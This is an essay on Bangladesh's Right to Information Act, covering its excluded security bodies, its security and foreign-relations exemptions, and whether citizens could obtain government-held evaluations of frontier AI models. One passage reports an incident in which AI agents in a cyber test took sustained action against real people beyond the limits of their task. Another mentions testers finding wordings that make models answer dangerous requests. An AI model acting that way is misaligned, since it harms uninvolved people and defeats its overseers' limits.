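# Security exemptions in freedom-of-information law and the withholding of frontier AI evaluations: the case of Bangladesh

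## How freedom-of-information law works and what governments test in AI models

A freedom-of-information law lets people demand records from public bodies, which must release them or give a lawful reason for withholding them. National security is one of the most familiar reasons. Bangladesh, which passed its law in 2009, calls this the right to information (RTI).

Some governments now hold reports on what the most capable AI models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how they behave under test. The drafters of freedom-of-information laws did not anticipate such records. If a citizen requests one of these reports and officials refuse on security grounds, they may be right, since it could be unsafe to publish a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. They may also want to conceal a model's poor results or their own mistakes in testing. The applicant cannot tell without seeing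 the report, so someone else must be able to find out. The rule for judging refusals determines who that is and what they may ask.

### A request, step by step

Suppose a citizen of Bangladesh wants the roads department's inspection report on an old bridge, which is a simpler first example than an AI model. The Government of Bangladesh's *Right to Information Act, 2009* (2009) sets out the procedure for requesting it.

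The citizen writes or emails the officer the department has appointed to handle requests, giving a name, an address, a clear description of the report and the form in which they want it, such as a copy or a chance to read it in the office. The required details do not include a reason for asking. Foreigners have no right to ask under the Act. The bodies that must answer requests, which the Act calls "authorities", include ministries, statutory bodies, private organisations that run on government or foreign grants, and firms that carry out public functions under a government contract.

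The officer then searches for the report. Every authority must keep an index of its information, and colleagues must help if the officer asks. The definition of information covers data, photographs and machine-readable records, but not note-sheets, the pages in a government file on which officials write comments and recommendations to one another. So the citizen may get the inspector's findings without learning what the inspector's superiors thought of them. If the department does not hold the report, the request may well end there. The *Country Report* by ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, points out that the Act has no procedure for passing a request on to the body that holds the record.

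The officer has 20 working days to supply the report, or 30 if a second office is involved. An officer who does not supply it must give written reasons within 10 working days. Silence past the deadline counts as a refusal, so the applicant can appeal. If an outside engineering firm supplied the report and regards it as secret, an officer who is inclined to release it must ask for the firm's views and take them into account, but the firm has no veto. With an AI evaluation, the officer would consult the model's developer in the same way.

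An appeal goes to the head of the office one level up, who has 15 days to rule on it. RTI Rating's *Bangladesh*, a scorecard that marks the country's access law out of 150 points, deducts a point because "the timeframe is 30 days". This appears to be a mistake, since 30 days is the time the applicant has to lodge the appeal. The main weakness of an internal appeal is that a superior of the officer who refused the request decides it.

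An applicant who loses again can complain to the Information Commission, a three-member body outside the department. The Commission can summon witnesses and inspect the disputed report itself, so it doesn't have to take the department's word for what the report contains. It normally has 45 days to decide, and at most 75. Its decisions bind the department, and it can fine an obstructive officer 50 taka a day, up to 5,000 taka. ARTICLE 19 notes that the Act bars the applicant from then going to court, so applicants depend heavily on the Commission being in place and doing its job.

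### Exclusions, exemptions and overrides

In the roads department example, the officer has found the inspection report and would rather not release it. The kind of legal rule determines what the officer has to prove to withhold it.

The law does not apply to excluded bodies, whatever their records contain. In Bangladesh, these are the security and intelligence agencies listed in the Schedule. If the department were an excluded body, the officer would not have to prove anything. If one of the listed agencies had commissioned a survey of the bridge outside its gates, the citizen could not get the survey from the agency, even if it recorded only rust. A reviewer would have little to do except check that the agency was on the list.

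A class exemption lets a government body withhold a type of information without showing that its release would cause harm. For instance, while a department is still choosing a contractor to repair a bridge, it can withhold the bids by showing only that they are bids. Section 7 of Bangladesh's Right to Information Act, which contains all 20 of the Act's exemptions, has one class exemption for any unfinished purchase and another for cabinet papers. RTI Rating deducted a point for each because neither requires a showing of harm.

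An exemption with a harm test is harder to invoke, because the officer has to show that disclosure would or may cause a stated harm. The officer could probably withhold a page marking where a small explosive charge would bring a bridge down, but not a page recording that the paintwork is overdue. Showing that disclosure "would" cause harm requires something close to a forecast, while "may" requires only a possibility. Bangladesh's security clause uses the weaker verb and covers information that "may, if disclosed, cause a threat" to the country's security, integrity and sovereignty. Even under the weaker test, the officer has to explain how the harm would come about, and a reviewer may not believe the explanation.

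A public-interest override requires officials to release exempt information when the public interest in it outweighs the harm. Suppose a page that would help a saboteur also shows a crack under a road that thousands of people use every day. Under a harm test alone, the department could withhold the page because releasing it would do real harm. With an override, the officer must also compare the danger from saboteurs with the danger from the crack. Bangladesh has no general override. Its closest equivalent is a rule that brings information about corruption and human-rights violations in the listed agencies back within the Act, and RTI Rating gave this rule one point out of four.

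Partial disclosure is the release of a record with only its exempt parts removed, such as an inspection report without its page on explosives. Under section 9 of the Act, an officer may not reject a request outright because part of the record is exempt, and must give the applicant whatever can reasonably be separated. The officer therefore has to justify secrecy page by page. Except in cases of corruption and human-rights violations, an excluded body has no such duty and the applicant has no reviewer to complain to, so exclusion restricts access much more than even a broad exemption does.

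### What an evaluation report contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, a status that no model keeps for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Within a year, the abilities described in a report on a frontier model can therefore be available in models that anyone can download.

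A government-commissioned evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities, safeguards or behaviour that a public body runs or pays for. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, is one example. The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attack a practice network called Zero Energy. The models had to find their own way in because nobody had deliberately planted one, and both Astra models succeeded.

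The network in that example serves the same purpose as test questions in other evaluations. In chemistry, a private firm may supply the questions. The company Scale, for example, produced a question set called DualChem in partnership with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry.

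A report also describes its method: which models the testers used, with what tools, for how many attempts and under what conditions. Readers need these details to interpret the scores. AISI, for example, ran its cyber tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards working, as they would be in public use. A reader who saw the scores without that warning would badly misread them, so an official who releases the scores but not the method may have withheld the more useful information.

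Tests of the safeguards produce a different kind of finding, such as a way of wording a dangerous request so that the model answers when it should refuse. This is equivalent to the page on explosives in the bridge report. The testers also judge how serious the danger is and whether it has grown since the last model. These conclusions may take up only one page in a hundred, but they would be the most useful part for most citizens.

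Besides the evaluation report, governments may hold correspondence with the developer about the terms of access, disputes over draft findings, and promises to fix faults. Governments depend on developers' cooperation for much of this testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. AISI's December report nevertheless covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's help. Letters about a dispute over access would interest the public and might contain no technical secrets.

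Testing bodies also hold records of incidents that occur during their tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, which the institute had reported in August, in which AI agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people beyond the limits of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and by 1 October had resumed most of its evaluations. AISI chose to publish this information, but a freedom-of-information law matters when a testing body would rather withhold such records.

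### Who commissions the tests

The best-known testing bodies are British and American. AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI; PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). CIO Dive reported that the American centre had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

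It is unclear how much the American centre still publishes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing seems a little too strong, or at least seems not to cover guidance, because NIST has a draft from the centre on evaluation practices open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The White House, meanwhile, finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not release it.

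### Why Bangladesh

Bangladesh is a useful case because one statute contains nearly all the devices that a government might use to withhold frontier AI evaluations. It has a list of excluded security bodies, exemptions by class, such as the one for secret information from a foreign government, and exemptions with a harm test. It also has a less usual requirement that an authority get the Information Commission's approval before it withholds information. An excluded-body list and a harm test can therefore be compared under the same Commission, without having to allow for differences between countries. RTI Rating gives the law, as written, 109 points out of 150 and calls it "a reasonably good law", with the blanket treatment of security bodies and the lack of a broad override among its main faults.

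The Act also has a record of a little over 17 years, as citizens have been able to make requests since 1 July 2009. The Commission must report every year on how many requests each authority received, how many it refused and under which provisions, and these reports are supposed to provide the evidence for judging the Act. The latest part of this record needs to be read with care, because the interim government removed the chief information commissioner in September 2024 and the post stayed vacant until 17 October 2026. On that date, the government appointed a new chief and two other commissioners, as bdnews24.com's *Nahreen Islam first woman to head Information Commission Bangladesh* (2026) reported.

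In February this year, the interim government issued an ordinance amending the Act to widen the definition of information, add duties to publish and double the fines. None of the changes listed in BSS's *Govt issues ordinance amending Right to Information Act* (2026) affected the security provisions. The ordinance lapsed in April without parliament's approval (The Daily Star, 2026; The Daily Observer, 2026), so the 2009 text appears to be in force.

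That text does not make clear which refusals need approval. The approval requirement is attached to the last of section 7's 20 exemptions, the one for cabinet papers, so it might apply only to those. But it refers to withholding information "under this section", and ARTICLE 19 takes it to cover refusals generally, a reading the wording favours. The English version cannot settle the question, because under section 36 the Bangla text prevails wherever the two conflict.

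## The security bodies that Bangladesh's Act leaves out

Section 32 of the Act excludes eight named bodies, most of them intelligence or police units. The army, navy, air force and ministry of defence are not on the list, although summaries of the Act often say that it excludes the military. Foreign security agreements are not in section 32 either, but fall under the exemptions in section 7. With one exception, the exclusion depends on which organisation holds a record, not on what the record contains. If a Bangladeshi agency commissioned a test of an AI model, whether the agency was on the list would matter more than anything in the results.

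### What section 32 provides

The English text that the Government of Bangladesh gazetted on 29 October 2009 divides the section into four sub-sections. Under sub-section (1), the Act does not apply to organisations "involved in state security and intelligence mentioned in the Schedule". To be exempt, a body must both do this kind of work and be listed in the Schedule. The coast guard, for example, does security work but is not listed, so the Act covers it.

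A listed body is exempt from the whole Act, including duties that have little to do with requests. It need not index its records, publish an annual report or appoint an officer to deal with the public. Older secrecy laws, such as the Official Secrets Act of 1923, probably still cover its papers too. Section 3 lets the Act override any existing law that obstructs the release of information, but this is unlikely to help someone seeking records from a body to which the Act does not apply.

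Sub-section (2) restores access to information about corruption and human-rights violations, and sub-section (3) sets the procedure for requesting it. Sub-section (4) lets the government change the list.

| Entry | Body, as the Schedule names it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National Security Intelligence (NSI) | Civilian intelligence agency |
| 2 | Directorate General Forces Intelligence (DGFI) | Military intelligence agency |
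| 3 | Defence Intelligence Units | Military, with no unit named |
| 4 | Criminal Investigation Department (CID), Bangladesh Police | Police detectives |
| 5 | Special Security Force (SSF) | Bodyguards for the country's leaders, drawn largely from the armed forces |
| 6 | Intelligence Cell of the National Board of Revenue | Tax investigators |
| 7 | Special Branch, Bangladesh Police | Police intelligence |
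| 8 | Intelligence Cell of Rapid Action Battalion (RAB) | Police intelligence |

The drafters often exempted only part of a larger organisation. They exempted the revenue board's intelligence cell but left the rest of the board under the Act. They also exempted only part of the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), an armed police unit, and only part of the wider police force.

Section 32 also leaves open what happens to a listed body's papers once someone else holds them. If the DGFI sends a report to the ministry responsible for technology, the ministry is an authority and would need an exemption in section 7 to withhold its copy. Contractors raise a similar problem, because an organisation that carries out public functions under a government contract is also an authority. A private laboratory that tested an AI model for the NSI might have to answer a request that the NSI could ignore, although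 the laboratory could argue that testing software is not a public function.

### Whether the armed forces are covered

The omission of the armed forces from the Schedule helps an applicant only if the forces count as authorities under the Act. The ministry of defence clearly does, because section 2(b) covers any ministry, division or office set up under the Rules of Business, which divide the government's work among its departments. The same wording should cover the Armed Forces Division, which coordinates the three services under the prime minister.

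It is harder to show that the armed services themselves are authorities under the Act. Bangladesh's constitution gives the president supreme command of them and leaves parliament to provide by law for raising and maintaining them. A lawyer could therefore argue that the army meets one of two definitions of an authority, either as an organisation "constituted in accordance with the Constitution" or as a statutory body. Neither definition fits perfectly, since the Army Act of 1952 is largely a code of discipline for a force that already existed. If both arguments failed, an applicant could still send the request to the ministry, because section 2(d) treats the head office of any department or directorate under a ministry as a unit that must provide information.

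The Schedule itself is the best evidence that the Act covers the armed forces in general, because its drafters would have had no reason to list the DGFI and the Defence Intelligence Units if the armed forces as a whole were already excluded. On the better reading, then, a citizen can make a valid request to army headquarters, and the army must either answer it or state its grounds for refusing under a section 7 exemption, though it may well have good grounds.

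The third entry, "Defence Intelligence Units", makes it hard to tell which bodies are excluded, because it is a description that the Act does not define. All the other entries identify a particular body or cell, which anyone can check against an organisation chart. The phrase might cover only the intelligence directorates of the army, navy and air force and their field units, or it might cover any military unit that gathers or analyses intelligence, including one that intercepts signals or breaks into computers. On the wider reading, an army cyber unit that tested a model's ability to find software flaws could plausibly claim to be excluded, while an engineering office in the same army that ran the same test on the same model could not.

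The unit would make that claim itself, without a gazette notice to warn the public. The government could settle the meaning under section 35, which lets it remove ambiguities by gazette notice if the result is consistent with the Act. The Commission could also rule on the meaning when deciding a complaint.

### Corruption and human-rights violations

Sub-section (2) lifts the exclusion for information "pertaining to corruption and violation of human rights" in the listed bodies. The "and" must surely mean "or", since otherwise a record of bribery would qualify only if it also recorded a human rights violation. The word "in" is a greater obstacle to disclosure. If the Special Branch keeps a file on bribe-taking at a port, the corruption is in the port's administration, not in the Special Branch, so the exception does not seem to cover the file.

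Most findings about an AI model would also fall outside the Act. If the NSI paid for a test of whether a model could help someone write malicious software, the results would concern neither corruption nor human rights, so the public would have no right to them under the Act. The Act would apply to the contract papers if an official had steered the testing contract to a relative. It might also apply to a test of the model's error rate if the agency had used the model to choose people for unlawful detention.

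A listed body that receives such a request must supply the information within 30 days, "subject to the approval of the Information Commission". The time limit is reasonable, since it is only about two days longer than the ordinary limit of 20 working days. The approval requirement is odd because it reverses section 7, which, at least on the reading that ARTICLE 19 favours, requires an authority to get the Commission's approval to withhold information. Under section 32, a listed body needs approval to release information, even when the body is willing and the record shows wrongdoing. The sub-section gives no grounds on which the Commission may refuse and sets no separate deadline for its decision.

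An inactive Commission therefore does more damage here than elsewhere in the Act. For about two years it had no commissioners, so nobody could give the approval. The Commission is working again, but with 22 staff instead of the 76 it was designed to have, according to bdnews24.com's *Information Commission will be ‘neutral, not pro-govt or pro-people’, says Nahreen Khan* (2026).

The procedure also has smaller gaps. A request counts as refused if an officer misses one of the ordinary deadlines in section 9, but that rule does not mention the 30-day limit in section 32. The applicant can probably still complain directly to the Commission, which may hear complaints about any time limit under the Act. Fines are harder to impose, because they fall on the officer in charge of requests, and a listed body may never have appointed one.

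The body that a record would embarrass is the first to decide whether the record pertains to corruption, and it does so before anyone outside has read it. The Commission could inspect the record after a complaint, but an applicant who does not know that the record exists is unlikely to complain.

### Changing the list, and the Indian model

Under sub-section (4), the government can add bodies to the Schedule or remove them by a notice in the gazette, "in consultation with the Information Commission". It must ask for the Commission's opinion but can ignore it. Parliament has no part in the decision. The only limit is the phrase in sub-section (1) about state security and intelligence, which a government could interpret broadly. If Bangladesh set up a centre for testing AI models and described its work as state security, a single notice might put the whole centre outside the Act, including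 its budget and published findings.

This arrangement most closely resembles section 24 of India's Right to Information Act 2005. Section 24 also excludes the security and intelligence bodies listed in a schedule, restores access in cases of corruption and human-rights violations, and lets the government amend the schedule by notice. The differences mostly favour the Indian applicant. India's exception covers "allegations" of corruption, so an applicant need not show that any corruption took place. Disclosure requires the Indian commission's approval only in human-rights cases, which have a time limit of 45 days. The government must also lay each change to the schedule before both houses of parliament, although it need not consult the commission.

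Bangladesh's exclusion is narrower than India's in one respect, because section 32 has no words excluding information that the listed bodies have given to the government. India also excludes information given to the central government, so an intelligence report stays protected when it reaches a ministry.

Such a list can also grow, as India's has. It now has more than two dozen entries, including entire paramilitary forces, though not the army, navy or air force. The government added the Central Bureau of Investigation, the country's main anti-corruption police, in 2011, and CERT-In, which handles reports of cyberattacks, in 2023. CERT-In's work is closer to testing AI models than the work of any body on Bangladesh's list, and much of its output is warnings for the public.

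### What changed in 2026

As far as published accounts show, the interim government's amending ordinance did not change section 32. According to UNB's *Right to Information*, the draft would have added two sub-sections to section 7 on when and how officials may withhold information, but BSS, the state news agency, did not include them in its published list of changes.

The RTI Forum, a civil-society group, called the ordinance a "farce", The Business Standard (2026) reported in February. In March, The Business Standard (2026) reported that the government had adopted none of the 37 recommendations the Forum submitted in 2025. The proposals named in the March article concern matters such as note-sheets, political parties and vacancies at the Commission. Only one, to reconcile the Act with the Official Secrets Act, relates to the security provisions. The list of demands in TI-Bangladesh's *TIB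 Flags Rollback of Critical Judicial and Human Rights Ordinances* (2026) does not mention section 32. Reformers may have judged that the exclusion was too hard to change, or that a working Commission mattered more.

The ordinance never became an Act. The law minister laid it before the new parliament on 12 March with 132 others, which gave members 30 days to decide on it. A special committee recommended approving 98 of the ordinances unchanged but held back others, including the right-to-information ordinance, for further review. The deadline passed on 10 April without a bill, and The Daily Star listed the ordinance among 13 that lapsed. Ministers said lapsed provisions could return as new bills, according to bdnews24.com's *Lawmakers pass 91 bills to decide 120 ordinances* (2026). None of these reports mentions any addition to the eight bodies, but the government could have added one by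 a separate gazette notice, so it is worth checking the gazette before relying on the 2009 list.

A law on another subject has since made the Schedule's coverage uncertain. On 10 September 2026 parliament voted to abolish RAB, which had faced years of allegations of human-rights violations and enforced disappearances. Its replacement, the Special Response Battalion, is a police unit led by a serving police officer. According to BSS's *JS passes SRB Bill to abolish RAB* (2026), the new battalion takes over RAB's staff, powers, property, registers, records and other documents.

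The opposition objected to that transfer. The newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) reported seven objections in all, and a fear that without independent oversight the new force would be RAB under another name. Human Rights Watch also criticised the change, which Deccan Chronicle's *Bangladesh Laws Weaken Human Rights Safeguards* (2026) described as a renaming.

The eighth entry still reads "Intelligence Cell of Rapid Action Battalion (RAB)", unless the government has changed it by notice. Read literally, it now refers to a body that no longer legally exists. An Act of parliament established the Special Response Battalion, which makes the battalion an authority, and the Schedule does not list its intelligence staff. Because the exclusion protects organisations rather than records, RAB's old intelligence files would have lost their protection when they were transferred.

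The government could argue that the new battalion inherited RAB's legal position together with its "orders, powers, authority", but that seems the weaker argument, because exclusion from the Right to Information Act was never one of RAB's powers. Section 32(4) also already provides a way to add a successor to the list.

If the exclusion survives, a family looking for a relative who disappeared after a RAB arrest has to argue that the files concern a human-rights violation, and the Commission has to approve their release. If the exclusion has lapsed, the family can make an ordinary request, and RAB has to justify withholding each part of the files. Now that there are commissioners to consult, the government could rule out ordinary requests with a single notice.

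A list of named organisations goes out of date whenever a government reorganises them, and this nearly happened to the sixth entry too. A 2025 ordinance would have split the National Board of Revenue into separate policy and management divisions, but it too lapsed in April.

### Criticism and defence of the exclusion

ARTICLE 19 has long opposed this kind of provision. Its principles for access laws, first published in 1999, hold that no public body should be wholly outside such a law, even if most of its work is properly secret. On this view, an intelligence agency would receive requests like any other public body and refuse most of them under an exemption.

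RTI Rating criticises section 32 for its "blanket exceptions for police, security and intelligence services", which overstates the exemption for police, since only three police units are on the list. The exclusion lowers Bangladesh's score very little. The law scores 25 out of 30 for scope, compared with 16 out of 30 for request procedures and 20 for exceptions and refusals. It loses two points for scope because only citizens may apply and three because of section 32. Three is the most that the scoring method can deduct for excluded agencies, so a list of thirty bodies would have lost no more points than a list of eight. The law's high total is therefore almost no guide to how much information the exclusion keeps secret.

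There is a serious case for leaving intelligence agencies out altogether. An agency that has to answer requests can reveal information even when it refuses them. If it tells most applicants that it holds no file on them, but tells one woman that her file is exempt, she learns that it is watching her. Informants and foreign partners may also share less if they think an outside reviewer could order the release of what they supply. Britain's Freedom of Information Act similarly does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

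The point about confidential files is valid, but a narrower rule would address it, such as letting an agency decline to confirm whether it holds a record. Bangladesh's Act has no such rule. Its exclusion also covers a listed agency's building contracts and accident reports, unless they show corruption or an abuse.

The case for exempting the CID is the weakest. Its detectives investigate fraud, murder and cybercrime, and section 7 already protects information whose disclosure would impede an investigation. The department also runs forensic laboratories whose results are used in court. If it tested an AI system for matching faces or reading seized phones, defendants would have a strong interest in knowing the error rate, but section 32 would let the department withhold it.

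## How the Act treats defence information and agreements with foreign states

The army and the ministry of defence are not in the Schedule, so they need one of the 20 exemptions in section 7 to withhold a record. The most likely to apply are clause (a) on national security, clause (b) on foreign relations and clause (c) on secrets received from foreign governments. No clause in section 7 mentions treaties, defence pacts or security agreements. The Act's definition of information includes contracts, and an authority can withhold an agreement only if one of these clauses covers it, as with any other document.

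### What clauses (a), (b) and (c) cover

In the government's gazetted English text, clause (a) covers anything that "may, if disclosed, cause a threat" to the country's "security, integrity and sovereignty". The word "may" already sets a low threshold, and "threat" lowers it further because a threat is only the possibility of harm. An officer could argue that a table of the army's fuel purchases might help an enemy work out how far army vehicles can travel. The clause has no word such as "serious" or "likely" that a reviewer could use to reject that argument.

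Other words in the clause narrow it. "If disclosed" means that releasing the information must cause the threat, so a record is not exempt merely because it concerns the army, and releasing a fact that everyone already knows is unlikely to cause a new threat. The threat must also be to Bangladesh, so danger to an ally or embarrassment to a supplier is not enough. Read literally, "and" would require a record to threaten security, integrity and sovereignty all at once. Few records could do that, so "and" probably means "or".

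Clause (b) covers foreign-policy information that "may affect the existing relationship" with another country, an international organisation or a regional alliance. "Affect" is a weak test, since a disclosure that improves a relationship also affects it. *The Right to Information Act in Bangladesh* (Murad and Hoque, 2011) gives the verb as "offend", which would require at least some damage. The Bangla text prevails, so an applicant refused under clause (b) may want to check which verb it uses.

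Clause (c) covers "any secret information received from a foreign government". The authority does not have to show harm, only that the information is secret and that a foreign government supplied it. The Act does not define "secret" or specify who decides, so an officer would probably rely on the sender's marking. The clause has no time limit, so a letter from 1975 would qualify if it was still secret.

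Clause (c) covers only information from governments, whereas clause (b) also mentions international organisations, so a confidential United Nations report would fall outside clause (c). If the British government sent Dhaka a secret evaluation of an AI model, clause (c) would cover all of it, including any pages with nothing dangerous in them, but the clause would not apply if the model's developer sent the same report.

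Murad and Hoque measure section 7 against a three-part test from ARTICLE 19's 1999 principles. To refuse a request, an authority should have to show that the information relates to a legitimate aim listed in the law, that disclosure threatens substantial harm to that aim, and that the harm outweighs the public's interest in the information. Clauses (a) and (b) meet the first requirement and a weaker form of the second, while clause (c) meets only the first. Murad and Hoque conclude that officials could apply the exceptions to any request. That conclusion is too strong for at least clause (c), which does not cover documents that Bangladesh wrote itself.

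Clause (c) may also be the hardest of the three to defend under the constitution. Article 39 allows "reasonable restrictions" on free expression to protect, among other things, the security of the state and friendly relations with foreign states, and clauses (a) and (b) roughly match those grounds. The constitution has no specific right to information, but Andaleeb and Haque argue in *Enforcement of the Right to Information Act, 2009* that article 39 and others imply one. If a court agreed, the government would have to explain why it is reasonable to withhold a foreign document whose release could do no harm.

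### A defence agreement with Japan

Bangladesh and Japan signed an agreement on the transfer of defence equipment and technology on 3 February 2026, when Bangladesh's interim government had only days left in office. Japan was represented by its ambassador and Bangladesh by a general, the principal staff officer of the Armed Forces Division, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Signing of the Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Defence deal with Japan will enhance capabilities, questions remain about timing* traced the initiative back about four years and reported that experts expected the agreement to strengthen the armed forces.

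Japan put the full text of its defence agreement with Bangladesh online, but bdnews24.com reported in *Bangladesh seals deal with Japan to acquire defence equipment, technology* (2026) that the equipment and technology Bangladesh would receive had not been disclosed.

The agreement can be public without revealing this because it leaves the choice of equipment for later. Under the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a joint committee decides what to transfer, using information it receives. Separate "detailed arrangements" then list the equipment, the parties to the transfer and the terms. The Armed Forces Division and the ministry of defence make these arrangements for Bangladesh. Neither is in the Schedule, so a citizen could ask either for a copy under the Act. There seem to be no reports of anyone doing so, but the wording of section 7 gives a fair idea of what would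 happen.

A request for the main agreement should succeed. The two governments made the text jointly, so Bangladesh did not "receive" it under clause (c). Even if Japanese officials drafted much of it, as the ministry might argue, Bangladesh adopted the text by signing it. In any case, the text is no longer secret, because it is on a Japanese government website. Its publication also defeats clauses (a) and (b), because it is hard to see how releasing it again could threaten Bangladesh's security or upset Japan.

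Clause (c) would clearly cover secret papers that Japan supplies under the agreement, such as a note to the joint committee on the range of a radar or a technical annex that Japan wrote and Bangladesh merely accepted. It would not cover a Bangladeshi study of which radars the air force needs, however sensitive, so the ministry would have to rely on clause (a) to withhold it.

Both governments make the detailed arrangements, so clause (c) again does not fit. Clause (a) would probably cover quantities, capabilities and delivery dates, but the argument for applying it to the price or the manufacturer's name is weaker. Clause (b) could cover even those if Japan had asked Bangladesh to keep them confidential, since ignoring the request "may affect" relations. A foreign state can therefore get nearly as much protection from clause (b) as from clause (c) by asking for confidentiality. Until a purchase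 is complete, the ministry needs neither clause, because the class exemption for unfinished purchases applies.

In May, BSS (2026) reported that the state minister for foreign affairs was asked about a proposed General Security of Military Information Agreement with the United States. The minister replied that Bangladesh would sign a defence agreement with any country only after consulting all the relevant agencies. Under an agreement of this type, each side normally promises to protect classified military information it receives from the other. Clause (c) already allows officials to withhold such information, but the agreement would commit them to doing so.

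Bangladesh's position would also differ if it held a copy of a treaty between other countries. Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan signed the Makkah Joint Defence Agreement on 7 August 2026. Later that month, Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament that the country would "positively" consider joining if invited, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh’s Makkah Pact Dilemma*. If one of the signatories had given Bangladesh a confidential copy, clause (c) would have covered the whole text, because Bangladesh had no part in making it. That protection would have ended by 21 October, when bdnews24.com published the full text in *Makkah defence pact* (2026).

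### Laying treaties before parliament

Article 145A of the constitution requires the president to have treaties laid before parliament, in a secret session if they are connected with national security. It does not require parliament to approve them. Turkey's government, by contrast, sent the Makkah pact to its parliament for ratification, according to Reuters' *Turkey submits Saudi-Pakistan defence pact to parliament for ratification, sources say* (2026).

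The public learns nothing from a secret session of parliament, but laying a treaty in one does not exempt it from disclosure under the Right to Information Act. Section 7 has no clause for treaties laid in secret. The closest is clause (q), which covers information that may be prejudicial to the special rights of parliament, but it fits a record of the debate better than the treaty itself. To withhold its copy of the treaty, a ministry would still need to show a possible threat under clause (a) or an effect on foreign relations under clause (b).

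Bangladesh signed the agreement with Japan nine days before the election, when it had no sitting parliament. BDMilitary's *Bangladesh Ratifies Landmark Defence Pact with Japan* dates the ratification step to 21 May, by which time members could have seen the text. It is unclear whether the government laid it before them. A secret session would have made little sense, because the text was already online. The detailed arrangements may never go to parliament, because the government could say that they are administrative deals between ministries, not treaties. If so, article 145A covers the published agreement but not the list of equipment.

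### What an authority must do before it withholds

Section 7 provides that no authority "shall be bound" to supply exempt information. This permits secrecy but does not require it, so the ministry of defence could release a paper that clearly falls within clause (a) if it saw good reason to.

An officer might still worry about older secrecy laws, including section 5 of the Official Secrets Act 1923 and the government servants' conduct rules of 1979. According to Murad and Hoque, officials have often used section 5 as an excuse to withhold harmless information. If the Right to Information Act requires release, the applicant should still prevail, because section 3 of that Act overrides such laws.

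The position is less clear when the Act permits release but does not require it. The Official Secrets Act might still apply, because a law that forbids an officer to hand over a defence paper does not obviously conflict with one that lets the officer choose. Section 31 protects officers from prosecution over information made public in good faith under the Act, which probably covers a voluntary release. But an officer who refuses avoids the risk altogether, and many would refuse for that reason. Section 3 also refers only to "existing" law, so it might not override a secrecy law passed after 2009.

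An authority must get the Information Commission's approval before withholding information, at least on the wider reading of the proviso to section 7. This could be a strong safeguard, because someone outside the department can examine the reasons before the applicant is refused. In most systems, this outside review happens only after the applicant complains.

However, the Act does not specify how the approval works. It sets no deadline for the Commission and gives the applicant no chance to be heard. The officer must send written reasons for a refusal within 10 working days, so the Commission would have about two weeks to approve the refusal, although it could take up to 75 days to review the same decision on a complaint. The Act also does not specify what happens if an officer refuses without approval. The refusal is presumably unlawful, and the applicant could complain on that ground alone.

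Approval can also make a later complaint harder to win, since the applicant would be asking the Commission to reverse itself. *Information Commission will be ‘neutral, not pro-govt or pro-people’, says Nahreen Khan* reported that Nahreen Islam Khan, the new chief information commissioner, has promised that the Commission will side with neither the people nor the government. Staying neutral will be difficult if the Commission has already accepted the government's reasons without hearing the other side. Having different commissioners handle approvals and complaints could partly solve this, but the Commission has only three, and a meeting needs the chief and one other.

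Bangladesh had no working Information Commission for about two years. Taken literally, the rule requiring the Commission's prior approval meant that no authority could lawfully withhold anything under section 7 in that period, including war plans. In practice, applicants had no Commission to hear that argument. Hearings on the pending complaints were due to begin on 16 November.

Because section 32 reverses the approval rule for the listed bodies, the Act can treat two copies of the same document differently. Suppose the DGFI, the military intelligence agency, writes a report on torture by its own officers and sends a copy to the ministry of defence. The ministry needs the Commission's approval to withhold its copy, while the DGFI needs approval to release the original. If the Commission does nothing, the law favours disclosure of the ministry's copy but not the DGFI's, so an applicant would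 do better to ask the ministry.

### Partial disclosure and the missing override

The partial-disclosure rule in section 9(9) should prevail where it appears to conflict with section 7. Section 7 applies "notwithstanding" every other provision of the Act, but section 9(9) applies notwithstanding section 7 and is the more specific rule. The gazetted English of section 9(9) is missing a negative, so read literally, it orders officers to hand over the exempt part. Nobody could have intended that, and here too the Bangla text governs.

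Partial disclosure of the Japanese arrangements might mean releasing the title, date, parties and total cost while blacking out the quantities and technical details. A citizen would learn that the government had bought radars and what they cost, but not what they could detect. The rule matters most for clause (c), which an officer might otherwise use to treat a whole file as secret because it contains one foreign letter. Clause (c) does not cover any Bangladeshi minutes, invoices or replies in the same file unless they repeat the letter's contents.

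An applicant cannot, however, argue that the public's need for an exempt passage outweighs the harm of releasing it. In The Daily Star's *We need a ‘public interest override’ in the RTI Act*, Shamsul Bari and Ruhi Naz of Research Initiatives, Bangladesh, call for a public interest override that would allow this, and note that most access laws passed since 1990 have one. In one of their examples, Ontario's information commission found a compelling public interest in parts of the records on a worker's death because they would show what the safety board had done about conditions at the company.

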